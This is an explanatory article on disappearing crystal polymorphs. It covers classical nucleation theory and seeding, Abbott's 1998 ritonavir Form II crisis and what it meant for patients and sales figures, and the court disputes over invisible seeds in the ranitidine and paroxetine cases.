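# Disappearing crystal polymorphs and discoveries that cannot be undone

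## How one crystal form can displace another

A disappearing polymorph is a crystal form that chemists have made and characterised, but whose original procedure later yields a different form. The best-known case is ritonavir, an HIV drug. In 1998, two years after its launch, a more stable form appeared and the maker could no longer produce the original. Chemists have reported similar losses for other drugs and a few sugars. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) describes a common sequence in which the first unusual batch contains both old and new crystals, the new form dominates later batches, and the old form then stops appearing.

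In these cases, chemists still know the recipe for the old crystal form and the molecule is the same, but a second form now exists in the building. The cases are therefore a useful test of what people mean when they call a discovery irreversible, and of whether anyone should plan for some findings made with AI as if they were permanent. Both questions depend on how one form displaces the other, which is ordinary physical chemistry.

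### One compound, several crystals

A polymorph is one of several crystal structures that a compound can form, each with the same molecules packed differently. Cocoa butter, the fat in chocolate, is a familiar example, with at least six forms numbered I to VI. According to *Sustainable industrial crop-based strategies for cocoa butter substitutes*, a 2026 review, forms I and II appear on uncontrolled cooling and soon turn into other forms, form V gives chocolate its gloss and snap, and form VI is the most stable. Form VI develops slowly in storage and often accompanies bloom, the pale film on old chocolate. *Spectral Pattern of Chocolate Production* gives melting points of about 32.4 °C for form V and about 35.5 °C for form VI.

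Chocolate makers get form V by tempering. They heat the chocolate to about 50 °C to melt every crystal, cool it to about 27 °C so that crystals start to form, then warm it again to between 29 and 32 °C. The unstable crystals then melt and, as *Texture, color, and sensory changes occurring in chocolate bars with filling* explains, form V crystals remain as seeds. A seed is a crystal particle that lets more of its own form grow without a new crystal having to form first. Form V is not the most stable form, and the most stable one may still appear if the chocolate is stored long enough.

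Solubility is usually the property that matters most in a medicine. A swallowed tablet has to dissolve before the gut can absorb the drug, and a more stable crystal form dissolves less because molecules leave it less readily. The difference may not matter for a drug that dissolves easily in either form, but it can matter a great deal for one that barely dissolves in water. Such drugs already tend towards poor and variable absorption, as Censi and Di Martino (2015) point out in *Polymorph Impact on the Bioavailability and Stability of Poorly Soluble Drugs*. *Drug polymorphism and dosage form design* lists animal studies of the effect for six drugs, including the antibiotic chloramphenicol palmitate and the ulcer drug cimetidine.

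Crystals that also contain water (hydrates) or another solvent (solvates) are not strictly polymorphs, because their composition differs. The same is true of different salts of the same drug. But these forms can displace one another in much the same way, and several of the famous cases involve them.

### Stable and metastable forms

At constant temperature and pressure, a process can happen by itself only if it lowers the free energy of the whole system. Under any given conditions, one crystal form normally has the lowest free energy and is the stable form. The others are metastable, but they can persist because an energy barrier separates them from the stable form. Diamond, for example, persists at ordinary pressure even though graphite has lower free energy, because its carbon atoms would have to break very strong bonds before they could rearrange into graphite.

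Stability also depends on conditions. Beckmann, in *Seeding the Desired Polymorph* (2000), reports three forms of the drug candidate abecarnil. Forms A and B swap their order of stability at roughly 60 to 70 °C, while form C is more stable than both at every temperature.

If one crystal form is more soluble than another by some factor, the free energy difference per molecule is kT times the natural logarithm of that factor, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. kT is roughly the thermal energy of one molecule. A fivefold difference in solubility corresponds to 1.6 kT, or about 4 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. Many pairs of forms differ by less. *Nucleation and Growth Kinetics in a Polymorphic System* (Cardew, Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues, 2026) gives solubilities for two forms of the anti-inflammatory drug tolfenamic acid that differ by only 9%.

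The most stable crystal form often does not crystallise first. In 1897 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wrote that a system leaving one state tends to pass into the state nearest to it in stability, and only later into the most stable one. Chemists call this Ostwald's rule of stages.

In *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) put a solution of a short peptide on graphite and used an atomic force microscope to watch one crystal form replace another. Islands of a metastable form appeared within 6 minutes and islands of the stable form after about 31. As the stable islands grew, the metastable ones dissolved, and in a more concentrated solution only the stable form was left after about 19 hours. Molecules from the metastable islands went back into solution and then joined the stable ones; no metastable island rearranged directly into a stable one.

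### The cost of starting a crystal

The usual explanation of Ostwald's rule comes from classical nucleation theory, which physicists and chemists developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Nucleation is the formation of the first crystal large enough to grow instead of redissolving. Wolf and Vekilov (2026) describe the standard theory in *Navigating Classical and Nonclassical Realms of Nucleation and Crystallization*.

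Take a solution that holds more of a compound than it can keep dissolved. Its supersaturation, S, is the dissolved concentration divided by the solubility of a given form, so the same solution has a different S for each form. Whenever S is above 1 that form can grow, and every molecule that joins the crystal lowers the free energy by kT ln S. A spherical cluster of radius r contains (4/3)πr³/v molecules, where v is the volume of one molecule. That gives a gain proportional to the volume. But the cluster also has a surface, where molecules sit in a poor compromise between crystal and liquid, and the surface costs an energy γ per unit area. The total is

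ΔG(r) = −(4πr³/3v) kT ln S + 4πr²γ

When r is small the squared term outweighs the cubed one. Each added molecule then raises the free energy, and the cluster will probably fall apart. When r is large the cubed term takes over and growth runs downhill. The turning point is the critical radius,

r* = 2γv / (kT ln S)

A cluster of exactly this size has an even chance of growing or dissolving. Typical critical clusters hold somewhere between a handful of molecules and about a thousand. Putting r* back into the first equation gives the height of the barrier:

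ΔG* = 16πγ³v² / 3(kT ln S)²

For a given compound at a given temperature, the barrier ΔG* is proportional to γ³/(ln S)². The rate at which nuclei form is exp(−ΔG*/kT) multiplied by a prefactor that reflects how often molecules attach to a cluster and how many are available. Because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier, raising the barrier by 10 kT cuts the rate by a factor of about 22,000. Nucleation is also random, like radioactive decay, so it has an average waiting time, but the exact moment a nucleus will form can't be predicted.

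Ostwald's rule follows if the less stable form has a sufficiently lower surface energy. The stable form always has the higher supersaturation, because it is less soluble, but the barrier to nucleation depends on the cube of surface energy and only on the square of the logarithm of supersaturation. Chen and colleagues argue that metastable crystals tend to have a lower surface energy because their structure is closer to that of the surrounding liquid. Sun and Ceder (2017), in *Induction time of a polymorphic transformation*, suggest that the molecules in a metastable form may also hold together less strongly. They add that there is only one stable form but potentially many metastable ones, so at least one of these is likely to have a low surface energy.

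In *Metastability and Ostwald Step Rule in the Crystallisation of Diamond and Graphite*, Donadio, Berrens and colleagues (2025) simulated molten carbon at pressures where diamond is the stable form and found that graphite crystallised first, at up to 15 gigapascals. At that pressure, they estimated a surface energy of 1.15 joules per square metre for graphite and about 2.0 for diamond. Most atoms in the liquid have three neighbours, as in graphite, while atoms in diamond have four.

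### A worked example

In this illustrative example, which describes no real drug, a compound has two crystal forms, A and B. Form B is one-fifth as soluble as A, so it is more stable, but its surface energy is twice as high. The solution's concentration is four times the solubility of A and therefore twenty times that of B. The nucleation barrier for A is 30 kT.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
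| Supersaturation, S | 4 | 20 |
| (ln S)² | 1.92 | 8.97 |
| Surface energy (A = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Surface energy cubed | 1 | 8 |
| Barrier | 30 kT | about 51 kT |
| Nucleation rate (A = 1) | 1 | about 1 in 2 billion |

If the molecules take up the same volume in both crystals, B's barrier is 30 × 8 × 1.92/8.97, or about 51 kT. That is 21.4 kT higher than A's, so with equal prefactors B nucleates about two billion times more slowly. If A's first nucleus takes one second on average to form in some vessel, B's takes about sixty years.

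Sun and Ceder treat two such forms as random processes competing for the same solution. The chance that B nucleates first is B's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, here one in two billion. That chance is negligible in a flask, but a single factory vessel may see a million separate nucleation events, so on these numbers a B nucleus would form about once in two thousand batches. When the barriers are closer, two chemists could follow the same instructions perfectly and get different crystals. In one of Sun and Ceder's examples, the stable form's barrier is only 2% higher (77.5 kT against 76 kT), and their formula gives it about an 18% chance of nucleating first.

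As A crystallises, the dissolved concentration falls to A's solubility. This reduces B's supersaturation from 20 to 5 and raises the barrier to forming B from clear solution to about 178 kT. Sun and Ceder argue that the first nucleus of B, the stable form, is then more likely to form on the surface of an existing A crystal, which lowers the barrier. Even so, some manufacturers have crystallised a metastable drug for months or years before the stable form appeared.

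The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If B's surface energy had been 1.5 times A's instead of twice, B's barrier would have been about 22 kT, and B would have nucleated some four thousand times *faster* than A, so nobody would have found form A by this route. The assumption of equal prefactors is also somewhat doubtful. Sun and Ceder defend it for simple salts, where differences in the exponential usually outweigh everything else, but they warn that it may fail for molecules that take several shapes in solution, as many drug molecules do.

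### How far to trust the theory

Nucleation theory is not very reliable for predicting absolute numbers. The chemist David Oxtoby remarked that it is one of the few sciences in which agreement to within several orders of magnitude counts as a major success. Experiments on the protein lysozyme show how large the error can be. As Wolf and Vekilov recount, the measured rates implied a surface energy about ten times lower than the value for an ordinary crystal face. Because the barrier formula cubes the surface energy, this changes the calculated barrier by a factor of a thousand. The crystals turned out to form inside small clusters of dense liquid, a stage that classical theory leaves out.

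In *A Falsifiability Test for Classical Nucleation Theory*, Beneduce, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested the theory's central assumption, that a tiny nucleus has the same properties as a large crystal. They designed a simulated mixture with three polymorphs that had equal bulk free energy and surface energies within about 3% of each other. Classical theory predicts equal nucleation rates, but in one set of 600 runs the three forms appeared 43, 15 and 0 times. The most common form was the one whose arrangement most resembled the local order already present in the liquid, which fits the old intuition about similarity better than it fits the classical equation.

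Ostwald acknowledged that his rule has exceptions. Theophylline form IV fits the rule well, since it is the drug's most stable form and *Open questions in organic crystal polymorphism* (2020) cites it as extremely difficult to crystallise. But the same article calls the rule a special case of a much larger landscape, and *Kinetic phase diagram for two-step nucleation in colloid-polymer mixtures* (2025) notes violations both of the rule and of the rival conjecture that the form with the lowest nucleation barrier comes first. Growth rates also affect which form appears first. Cardew and colleagues analysed 3,434 crystallisations of tolfenamic acid in small vials and show that a stable form can nucleate first but grow so slowly that a faster-growing metastable form starts later and still appears first. In the peptide experiment on graphite, the crystals began as single rows of molecules, which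 have no classical nucleation barrier, but the metastable form still came first.

Sun and Ceder think the classical account is enough to explain crystallisation in stages, without the newer theories. That dispute is unresolved, but whichever side is right, displacement requires only that the stable form be slow to start forming and then grow quickly once it has started.

### What a seed does

A seed of form B removes the wait for nucleation because it is a piece of B already larger than the critical radius, so it grows at once. The two-billion-fold handicap in the example applies to forming the first nucleus of B. A seed does not have to cross the nucleation barrier, whether that barrier is 51 kT or 178 kT.

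If the seed lands in a vessel where A has already crystallised, the liquid is saturated with respect to A and so still five times supersaturated with respect to B. As the seed takes molecules out of solution, the concentration falls below A's solubility, and A crystals dissolve to make up the loss until none are left. A seed a few nanometres across can displace crystals millions of times its size in this way, even though small crystals are normally more soluble than large ones. Sun and Ceder worked out that, in a solution saturated with the metastable form, a critical nucleus of the stable form has exactly the same solubility as the bulk metastable crystals. Any larger crystal of the stable form is less soluble than the metastable crystals, so it grows as they dissolve.

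Seeds also multiply in a stirred vessel, because growing crystals chip and splinter, and each fragment can act as a new seed. This is called secondary nucleation. Beckmann mentions a case in which the seed material contained 5% of a stable form as an impurity and the product contained 50%.

Cardew and colleagues found that the pure metastable form of tolfenamic acid stayed unchanged in isopropanol for several months, whether or not they stirred it. When they added seeds of the stable form and stirred, using the same solvent in the same room, it converted to the stable form in hours.

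Seeding a crystal can take an extremely small amount of material. Bučar and colleagues calculate that a crystal just visible to the naked eye, weighing about a millionth of a gram, contains some 10¹⁶ molecules. The largest estimate of a working seed is a few million molecules, so that one speck contains enough material for up to ten billion seeds. This calculation doesn't establish whether such specks travel between laboratories and spoil crystallisations there, which drug companies have disputed in court.

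Seeds do not work equally well in both directions. A seed of A will grow in a solution supersaturated with respect to A, but it does not protect A once B is present, because B keeps growing after A has stopped. Beckmann advises process chemists that adding seeds of the old form cannot save it from transformation, since the problem is caused by nuclei of the other form.

For one form to displace another in this way, four things have to be in place:

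1. A form that is more stable than the old one under the conditions of the process. A change of temperature can be enough to reverse the order, as with abecarnil A and B.
2. A seed of that form. Without one the process has to wait for spontaneous nucleation, which may take minutes or longer than anyone will be in business.
3. A medium in which molecules can move from one crystal to the other, such as a solution, a melt or a damp filter cake. Beckmann reports fast transformations in unstirred slurries with as little as 5% solvent, and says that dry solids transform much less often.
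4. Supersaturation with respect to the new form. This comes free wherever old crystals sit in their own saturated solution, because the new form is less soluble. It fails when the liquid is hot or dilute enough to dissolve both.

Even with all four in place, the speed varies enormously. Beckmann describes a steroid whose unstable form changed only slowly in suspension. Bučar and colleagues point out that chemists can prepare and keep the various forms of many compounds even when other forms are known to be present, and conclude that every system has to be studied on its own.

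*Polymorph Screening and Investigation of Charge Transport of ditBuC6-BTBT* (2025) describes a conspicuous change in an organic semiconductor. The chemists' first recrystallisations gave only a form they called Ia, whose crystals lasted for months at room temperature. After they discovered a more stable form, II, crystals of Ia turned into II within days. After a year of further screening, the recrystallisations that used to give Ia gave II. The chemists attribute this to seeds of form II in the surroundings, which fits the observations, but they inferred the presence of seeds from the outcome.

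## Ritonavir: the HIV drug whose original form could no longer be made

Chemists at Abbott Laboratories, an American drug company, discovered ritonavir in late 1992. The drug blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. Abbott applied for approval in December 1995, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval on 1 March 1996, according to *Abbott Norvir*, a notice in the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet. Abbott sold the drug as Norvir, in semisolid capsules or as a liquid. Abbott's chemists had looked for other crystal forms but knew of only one, now called Form I.

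Most of what outsiders know about the next four years comes from Abbott's own staff. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) gives the chemists' account. On 15 October 1998, Abbott managers and an outside consultant spent an afternoon answering questions from about 50 patient advocates. An association of AIDS physicians taped the meeting and published edited transcripts, and one of the advocates wrote a separate report. These accounts disagree with each other in a few places and with later reviews on some points.

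### Why the capsule was vulnerable

Patients absorb hardly any ritonavir from the solid drug in any crystal form, so both versions of Norvir contained ritonavir already dissolved. The capsule held a lot of drug in a small volume. Chemburkar and colleagues explain that its filling was a nearly saturated solution of Form I. Such a solution is stable if Form I is the only form that exists, but it is heavily supersaturated with respect to any much less soluble form. The capsule had met three of the four conditions for displacement since its launch and lacked only a seed crystal.

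The rules of the time gave Abbott little reason to worry. According to guidance from a 1997 international conference on drug regulation, there was little scientific rationale for controlling polymorphs in a product that is a solution. That reasoning is sound as long as the drug stays dissolved, which the guidance assumed it would. Abbott's chemists later compared solutions made from the two forms and found identical spectra, so a dissolved molecule keeps no trace of the crystal it came from.

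Chemburkar and colleagues measured how much of each form dissolves in several solvents. The ratios in the last column follow from their figures.

| Solvent | Temperature | Form I (mg/mL) | Form II (mg/mL) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol and water, 100:1 | 5 °C | 90 | 19 | 4.7 |
| Ethanol and water, 90:10 | 5 °C | 234 | 60 | 3.9 |
| Ethanol and water, 85:15 | 5 °C | 294 | 61 | 4.8 |
| Ethanol and water, 75:25 | 5 °C | 170 | 30 | 5.7 |
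| Ethyl acetate | 25 °C | 14.87 | 5.45 | 2.7 |
| Ethyl acetate | 70 °C | 1250 | 825 | 1.5 |

In cold ethanol and water, a solution saturated with Form I is therefore about 4 to 6 times supersaturated with respect to Form II, close to the fivefold gap in the worked example above. The capsules contained a different mixture, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

### Ten bad batches

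The first sign of trouble came from a routine dissolution test, which measures how readily the drug dissolves out of a finished capsule. Abbott could run this test on most medicines within minutes of making the tablets, but Norvir's gelatinous capsules had to settle for five days first. If a batch failed, the FDA-approved procedure was to hold it and test it again on day 25.

Lichter, Abbott's director of international pharmaceuticals manufacturing, told the advocates that about 240 batches had passed, with no downward drift in the results, before ten in a row failed in late May and early June 1998 (Lichter 1998, in *Norvir Community Update*). Because of the 25-day rule, Abbott had no confirmed failure until the end of June. Chemburkar and colleagues put the first failures in "early 1998", but Lichter's date is probably better because he spoke within five months of the event, with a chart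 of the test results in front of him. Stephen Byrn, a crystallisation specialist at Purdue University whom Abbott had called in as a consultant, also dates the new form to May or June (Byrn 1998, in *Norvir Community Update*).

The investigators found fine needles in the failed capsules, whereas Form I usually grows as flat rods. They called the new crystals Form II. Within a few days of their taking samples into Abbott's laboratories for study, every lot of ritonavir the chemists prepared there was Form II. The chemists repeatedly failed to make Form I until they developed a new process.

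On 27 July 1998, Abbott Laboratories publicly warned of shortages of Norvir capsules, offered the liquid as a substitute and admitted that it had no solution yet (*Abbott Announces Difficulty Manufacturing Norvir (Ritonavir) Capsules*, 1998).

### From one capsule line to Italy

Abbott first tried to find or build a production line free of Form II. When Form II appeared on the main capsule line, Lichter's staff moved production to a smaller line used for the launch, but it soon appeared there too. They rebuilt the smaller line to roughly the standard for injectable drugs, with new tanks, new pipes and filtered air, but the first batch contained crystals. Form II then contaminated the analytical laboratories. Abbott next rebuilt the main line, which failed again, and committed several million dollars to a new plant in Puerto Rico on an eight-week schedule. It abandoned the plant once the chemists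 understood how insoluble Form II was.

Meanwhile, an outside contractor was making trial batches of a newer soft capsule for Abbott, and crystals formed in those immediately. Staff later also found Form II in the bulk drug and the liquid in both North Chicago and Italy. Lichter estimated that Form II took five or six weeks to reach every place that handled the product.

Scientists who had been exposed to Form II travelled to the Italian plant to find out whether anyone had changed the manufacturing process. Until then, nobody had detected Form II in the bulk drug, but soon after the visit, significant amounts turned up in the Italian product. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether this was a coincidence and call the origin of Form II highly debatable. Lichter, however, found it inconceivable that the outbreaks were independent, and said that material could travel on people moving between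 production areas and laboratories.

The outbreaks were probably connected. About 240 good batches were followed by failures at several sites within two months, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the failures were unrelated. It is less clear that people carried the seeds. The capsule lines and the contractor all needed bulk ritonavir, so a few contaminated drums, rather than dust or clothing, could have carried the seeds to them. Abbott's earlier failure to find Form II in its bulk drug is only weak evidence against this, because a seed can be far too small for ordinary tests to detect, and Lichter conceded that at first his staff did not know how to test for Form II at all. Italy made its own bulk drug, so delivery by drum is less likely there. But the visitors had come to investigate, so the plant was more likely to find Form II after they arrived even if they had not brought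 it.

Eugene Sun, the physician who led Abbott's antiviral work, mentioned a better comparison at the October meeting. Volunteers in a trial of another HIV drug were still taking ritonavir in the newer soft capsules, from a stock that Abbott had made before Form II appeared. Abbott had tested those capsules and found nothing wrong with them, but when the contractor made similar capsules after the outbreak, they crystallised at once. So the formulation alone did not produce Form II within that time, and something must have entered the later batches. The comparison can't show whether it came in with the drug, the equipment or the staff.

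Two laboratory results point to seeds in particular. Byrn reported that the investigators went back to Form I in a seed-free setting and searched again for Form II, but still could not produce it even though they now knew it existed. Chemburkar and colleagues used ultrasound to dissolve Form II, making a highly supersaturated solution, then added seeds of Form I while keeping the vessel closed to prevent contamination. Only Form I crystallised, although the solution was even more supersaturated with respect to Form II. But if any Form II was present, the product was always Form II, whether or not they had added Form I seeds.

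In October 1998 the people closest to the problem thought the change was permanent. Byrn said the world had changed and making Form I was now impossible. Sun told the advocates that Abbott could never go back to Form I, according to *NORVIR Update*, a report by the patient advocate Jules Levin. But at the same meeting, Lichter said Abbott was trying to make bulk drug that was nearly all Form I. Less than seventeen months later, Abbott's chemists submitted a paper describing a process that did this reliably, even in areas contaminated with Form II.

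### Two ways to pack one molecule

Ritonavir is a long, flexible molecule with several groups that can form hydrogen bonds, the attractions between a hydrogen atom on one group and an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another. As Bučar and colleagues describe the two structures, Form I consists of stacks that resemble the pleated sheets in proteins. Its amide groups bond to one another, while the hydroxyl group bonds to a nitrogen atom in a thiazole ring. That pairing is fairly unusual, and a later statistical survey of known crystal structures indicated that it was improbable given the better partners available. In Form II, each molecule joins two neighbours through a total of eight hydrogen bonds, which link amide groups to each other and to hydroxyl groups, so that every strong hydrogen-bond donor and acceptor in the molecule has a partner.

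Chemburkar and colleagues attribute Form II's low solubility to its hydrogen bonds. They thought no one could find another polymorph as insoluble or more so, since Form II's hydrogen bonding was already as complete as possible.

A ritonavir molecule has to change shape to fit into Form II. Wang, Rosbottom and Turner (2021), in *Molecular, Solid-State and Surface Structures of the Conformational Polymorphic Forms of Ritonavir*, used quantum-mechanical calculations and found that the shape in Form I is more stable. Abbott's chemists had earlier seen two shapes of the molecule in solution, in a ratio of roughly 99 to 1, but could not firmly match them to the two crystals. If the rare shape is the one in Form II, only about one dissolved molecule in a hundred has the right shape to join a Form II nucleus at any moment. That would help to explain why Form I appeared first and Form II went unseen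 for so long. The scarcity of the rare shape would slow the growth of an established Form II crystal much less, because dissolved molecules can keep switching between shapes.

A 99 to 1 ratio corresponds to an energy difference of about 11 kilojoules per mole near room temperature. On the same assumption, the molecular shape in Form II is less stable by that amount, and the crystal's better hydrogen bonding must slightly more than offset the difference.

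The solubilities give an estimate of how much is left over. If the solution is ideal, meaning that dissolved molecules do not affect one another, the formula from the previous section applies. For ethyl acetate at 25 °C,

ΔG = RT ln(14.87 / 5.45) = 2.48 × 1.00 ≈ 2.5 kJ/mol

Here R is the gas constant and RT is the per-mole equivalent of kT, so the gap is about 1 kT per molecule.

The real gap cannot depend on the solvent, so results in other solvents can be used to check the assumption, and they cast some doubt on it. Abbott's figures, also at 25 °C, give 2.2 kJ/mol for a 2:1 mixture of ethyl acetate and heptanes, but only 1.1 kJ/mol for a 1:2 mixture. The solubilities in the 1:2 mixture are only 0.33 and 0.21 mg/mL, so a small measurement error would greatly change that estimate.

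Melting data give an independent estimate of the free-energy gap between the two forms. Form I melts at about 122 °C and absorbs 78.2 joules per gram, while Form II melts at about 125 °C and absorbs 87.8. With a molar mass of 721 g/mol, and assuming that the heats of melting do not change with temperature, the gap is about 2.1 kJ/mol at 25 °C. A range of 2 to 2.5 kJ/mol seems a fair estimate.

This small difference caused a lot of trouble and was hard to predict. Chemists usually take higher density as a sign of greater stability, and Form I has the higher calculated density even though it is the less stable form.

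Form II was also difficult to manufacture. Half of the bulk lots that crystallised as Form II failed specifications, mainly because of leftover solvent and impurities. One impurity, a carbamate, stayed in the liquid when Form I crystallised but became trapped in Form II crystals. Abbott therefore still wanted to make Form I, even after it had a capsule that worked with either form.

### Where the first seed came from

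Seeds can explain how Form II spread but not how it started. In the Abbott work that Bučar and colleagues summarise, ritonavir solutions crystallised as Form II only when Form II seeds were already present. One part per million was enough, which for a one-gram laboratory sample is a single, barely visible speck. The first crystal of Form II must therefore have formed without a Form II seed, under conditions that Abbott had not reproduced.

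The investigators first looked for changes and found one significant one in the bulk process, in the washing steps just before the final crystallisation. The old sequence alternated potassium carbonate, which is alkaline, with citric acid, and finished with citric acid and then water. Abbott had added another wash of dilute potassium carbonate before the water to remove certain impurities. At least 12 lots made after this change went into capsules that passed the dissolution test, and Chemburkar and colleagues conclude that the new wash could not be directly responsible. In their plots, the appearance of Form II did not correlate with the drug's potency, its total and individual impurities, its largest unknown impurities, its acidity or its content of non-crystalline material.

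This is good evidence against a cause that produces Form II whenever it is present, but much weaker evidence against one that rarely does. If each lot after the change had a one in ten chance of starting Form II, there would still be a 28% chance of twelve lots in a row without it. The plots might also fail to show a correlation with the true original cause, because once seeds were loose in the factory, whether a lot failed would have depended on its exposure to them and not on its own chemistry.

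Lichter gave the advocates two possible explanations. One was a single event that Abbott had not been able to identify or recreate. The other, which he thought better supported, was a change in conditions such as acidity, impurities or temperature cycling. He doubted that anyone would ever know for certain.

Abbott's chemists later proposed, more specifically, that a breakdown product of ritonavir might have helped Form II crystallise. They found that a base very quickly breaks ritonavir down into a product that contains a carbamate group and has a shape similar to that of the ritonavir molecule in Form II. This product is less soluble than ritonavir, so it might have crystallised first if a bulk solution lost some solvent. Its surface could then have served as a template for the first nucleus of Form II. This process, called heterogeneous nucleation, would have lowered the barrier to forming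 that nucleus.

The hypothesis explains how Form II could have appeared with none already present, and where molecules already in the right shape could have come from. It also explains how 240 batches could have been made without Form II, because it depends on a combination of accidents that might easily not occur in that many. It makes the altered wash look slightly more relevant, since the last chemical to touch the drug before the water rinse was now a base instead of an acid. Chemburkar and colleagues do not make that connection, and the 12 good lots mean that the wash can at most have raised the odds. There is no direct evidence that crystals of the breakdown product were present when the first batch failed, so the hypothesis describes a plausible route to the first seed, but the actual route is still unknown.

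### What happened to the patients

Norvir capsules disappeared from the market, but the liquid stayed on sale throughout. The documents from 1998 do not support the claim by Bučar and colleagues that Norvir disappeared from the market and left tens of thousands of AIDS patients without medication.

Lichter said that 70,000 people worldwide were taking ritonavir, mostly as capsules. Horn (1998), in *The Trouble With Norvir*, an article for the HIV magazine *POZ*, gives 65,000. Either way, tens of thousands of people had to change how they took the drug. None of them should have received a faulty capsule, since Abbott caught the bad batches before distribution and its tests on earlier batches showed normal dissolution.

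In a letter to doctors that July, Abbott Laboratories (1998) explained the switch. The liquid contained the same active ingredient at 80 milligrams per millilitre, so 7.5 millilitres replaced six capsules. The FDA had cleared Norvir for children as well as adults, and doctors already had experience with the liquid from the drug's early trials. Levin reported that Abbott was making enough to meet worldwide demand. A later notice, aidsmap's *Abbott on ritonavir (Norvir™)*, confirms that everyone taking the drug worldwide had switched to the liquid.

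Form II could have made the liquid unusable too. Sun acknowledged isolated cases of crystals in refrigerated bottles. Abbott had allowed patients to refrigerate the liquid, but now told them to keep it between 68 and 77 °F (20 to 25 °C), warm enough for Form II to stay dissolved and cool enough to limit chemical breakdown. In the ethanol and water mixtures that Abbott tested at 5 °C, no more than 61 milligrams of Form II dissolved per millilitre, less than the 80 in the medicine. The liquid had a different recipe, but the comparison suggests that it had little margin against crystallising in a refrigerator. Sun called the liquid a safety net and said the next drug might not have one.

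Some patients suffered even though supply was continuous. The liquid tasted so bad that Abbott paid consultants to find foods that would mask it, and chocolate-hazelnut spread on crackers ranked first. An advocate from Colombia, where few patients could afford such foods, described a more serious problem (transcript in Dintruff, Prachar and colleagues, 1998, *Norvir Community Update*). Patients there had trouble reading the lines on the dosing cup and took too much. When they ran out early, pharmacies refused them a new bottle, and they went without the drug for days or a week. A Canadian patient had not stocked up before the capsules ran out because pharmacists had said there was no shortage.

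Tens of thousands of patients lost the capsule and had to take an unpleasant liquid instead, and some of them had gaps in treatment. Missed doses give HIV a chance to develop resistance. Nobody at the meeting offered a count of patients who missed doses or gave up ritonavir because of the liquid, so the size of this harm is unknown.

The capsules were unavailable for about a year. The Pink Sheet's *Norvir* reports that Abbott redesigned the newer soft capsule to work with either crystal form and applied for approval while the liquid remained on sale. An outside contractor made the new capsules. They became available to patients in the week of 5 July 1999, according to The Pink Sheet's *Abbott Norvir Capsule Production Problem Leaves Liquid As Only Formulation*.

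### The $250 million figure

Accounts of the case often put Abbott's loss at more than $250 million, which Bučar and colleagues describe as an estimate of lost revenue. In its annual report for 1998, however, Abbott Laboratories recorded $250 million as Norvir's sales for the year.

The quarterly filings make a loss of that size in 1998 hard to believe. Norvir sales were $125.5 million in the first half of the year, according to Abbott Laboratories' *Form 10-Q* (1998) for the period to June, and $197.0 million in the first nine months, according to the company's next *Form 10-Q* (1998). By subtraction, sales were about $71.5 million in the third quarter, when Abbott announced the shortage, and about $53 million in the fourth. Sales in the second half of the year were therefore almost equal to those in the first half.

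Some of the third-quarter sales may have come from pharmacies and patients buying up the last capsules, and the weaker fourth quarter could be the start of a real decline. Abbott may also have lost potential growth, or sales in 1999. The company told investors that it could not quantify the effect on future sales. But a $250 million loss in revenue would equal a full year's sales of a drug that Abbott never stopped selling. It seems more likely that someone mistook the sales figure for a loss and later writers copied it, although the matching numbers are the only evidence for that.

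Abbott could not recover the millions it had committed in Puerto Rico, and it also paid for rebuilt production lines, outside laboratories and months of work by large teams. Lichter said the chairman had told them to keep patients supplied whatever it cost. None of these accounts gives a total cost.

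## Ranitidine and paroxetine: the dispute over invisible seeds

Nobody at Abbott saw the seeds that spoiled batches of ritonavir, so the chemists inferred their presence based on which batches failed and when. Other drug companies have fought over the same kind of inference in court, because years of monopoly could depend on it. Two of the longest fights concerned ranitidine hydrochloride, which Glaxo sold as the ulcer drug Zantac, and paroxetine hydrochloride, which SmithKline Beecham sold as the antidepressant Paxil.

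### What the contamination claim requires

The claim is that stray crystals of a new form can stop an established process from producing the old one. For this to happen, these seeds must be too small to notice, travel from one place to another, survive until the solution is ready to crystallise, and determine which form grows.

The size of the seeds is the easiest part to accept. Bučar and colleagues estimate that a barely visible speck could hold up to 10¹⁰ seeds. Posner (2003), the trial judge in the paroxetine case, *SmithKline Beecham Corp. v. Apotex Corp*, allowed ten million molecules per seed and still got more than a hundred million seeds. His count is about right, since such a speck, a millionth of a gram of paroxetine hydrochloride, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁵ molecules. At a typical density for a drug crystal, each of his seeds would be a cube about 0.17 micrometres wide, too small for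 an ordinary light microscope to show clearly.

Dust could carry seeds from place to place. City air holds about a million particles of half a micrometre or more per cubic foot, and a person sitting still gives off roughly a million particles a minute. But those figures cover all dust, and nobody in these disputes had a figure for how much of it was the drug. The best support Bučar and colleagues offer for airborne seeding is a crystallisation textbook by J. W. Mullin, who wrote that the air of a laboratory inevitably becomes contaminated with any crystal form made there. Seeds could also arrive much more simply, because a chemist who starts from the commercial drug brings grams of the new form into the laboratory.

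The seeds' survival is more doubtful. According to the Pink Sheet, a lawyer at the ranitidine trial asked a witness named Glusker how long airborne seeds of the drug would survive at 75% humidity, and Glusker replied that they wouldn't. Presumably they would take up water and dissolve. Seeds also dissolve in any liquid that is hot or dilute enough, so they must either arrive after the solution has become supersaturated or survive without fully dissolving. The second possibility has some plausibility because, by Mullin's account, an ordinary aqueous solution can contain over a million solid particles per cubic centimetre, of which some may be dirt and some may be undissolved drug.

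Chemists know from deliberate seeding that a seed can determine which form grows, but one stray seed won't necessarily do so for every compound. Chemists can keep several forms of many compounds in the same laboratory.

In a 1995 review, Jack Dunitz and Joel Bernstein argued for unintentional seeding but conceded that the seeds had "never actually been directly observed". Twenty years later, in the follow-up *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*, Bučar, Bernstein and colleagues could still cite no direct observation of a stray seed starting a crystallisation. The nearest thing was a 2013 study in which chemists determined the structure of a crystal less than a micrometre across, present in picogram amounts inside a different polymorph. Even one picogram of a drug like paroxetine weighs about 160 times as much as a seed of ten million molecules.

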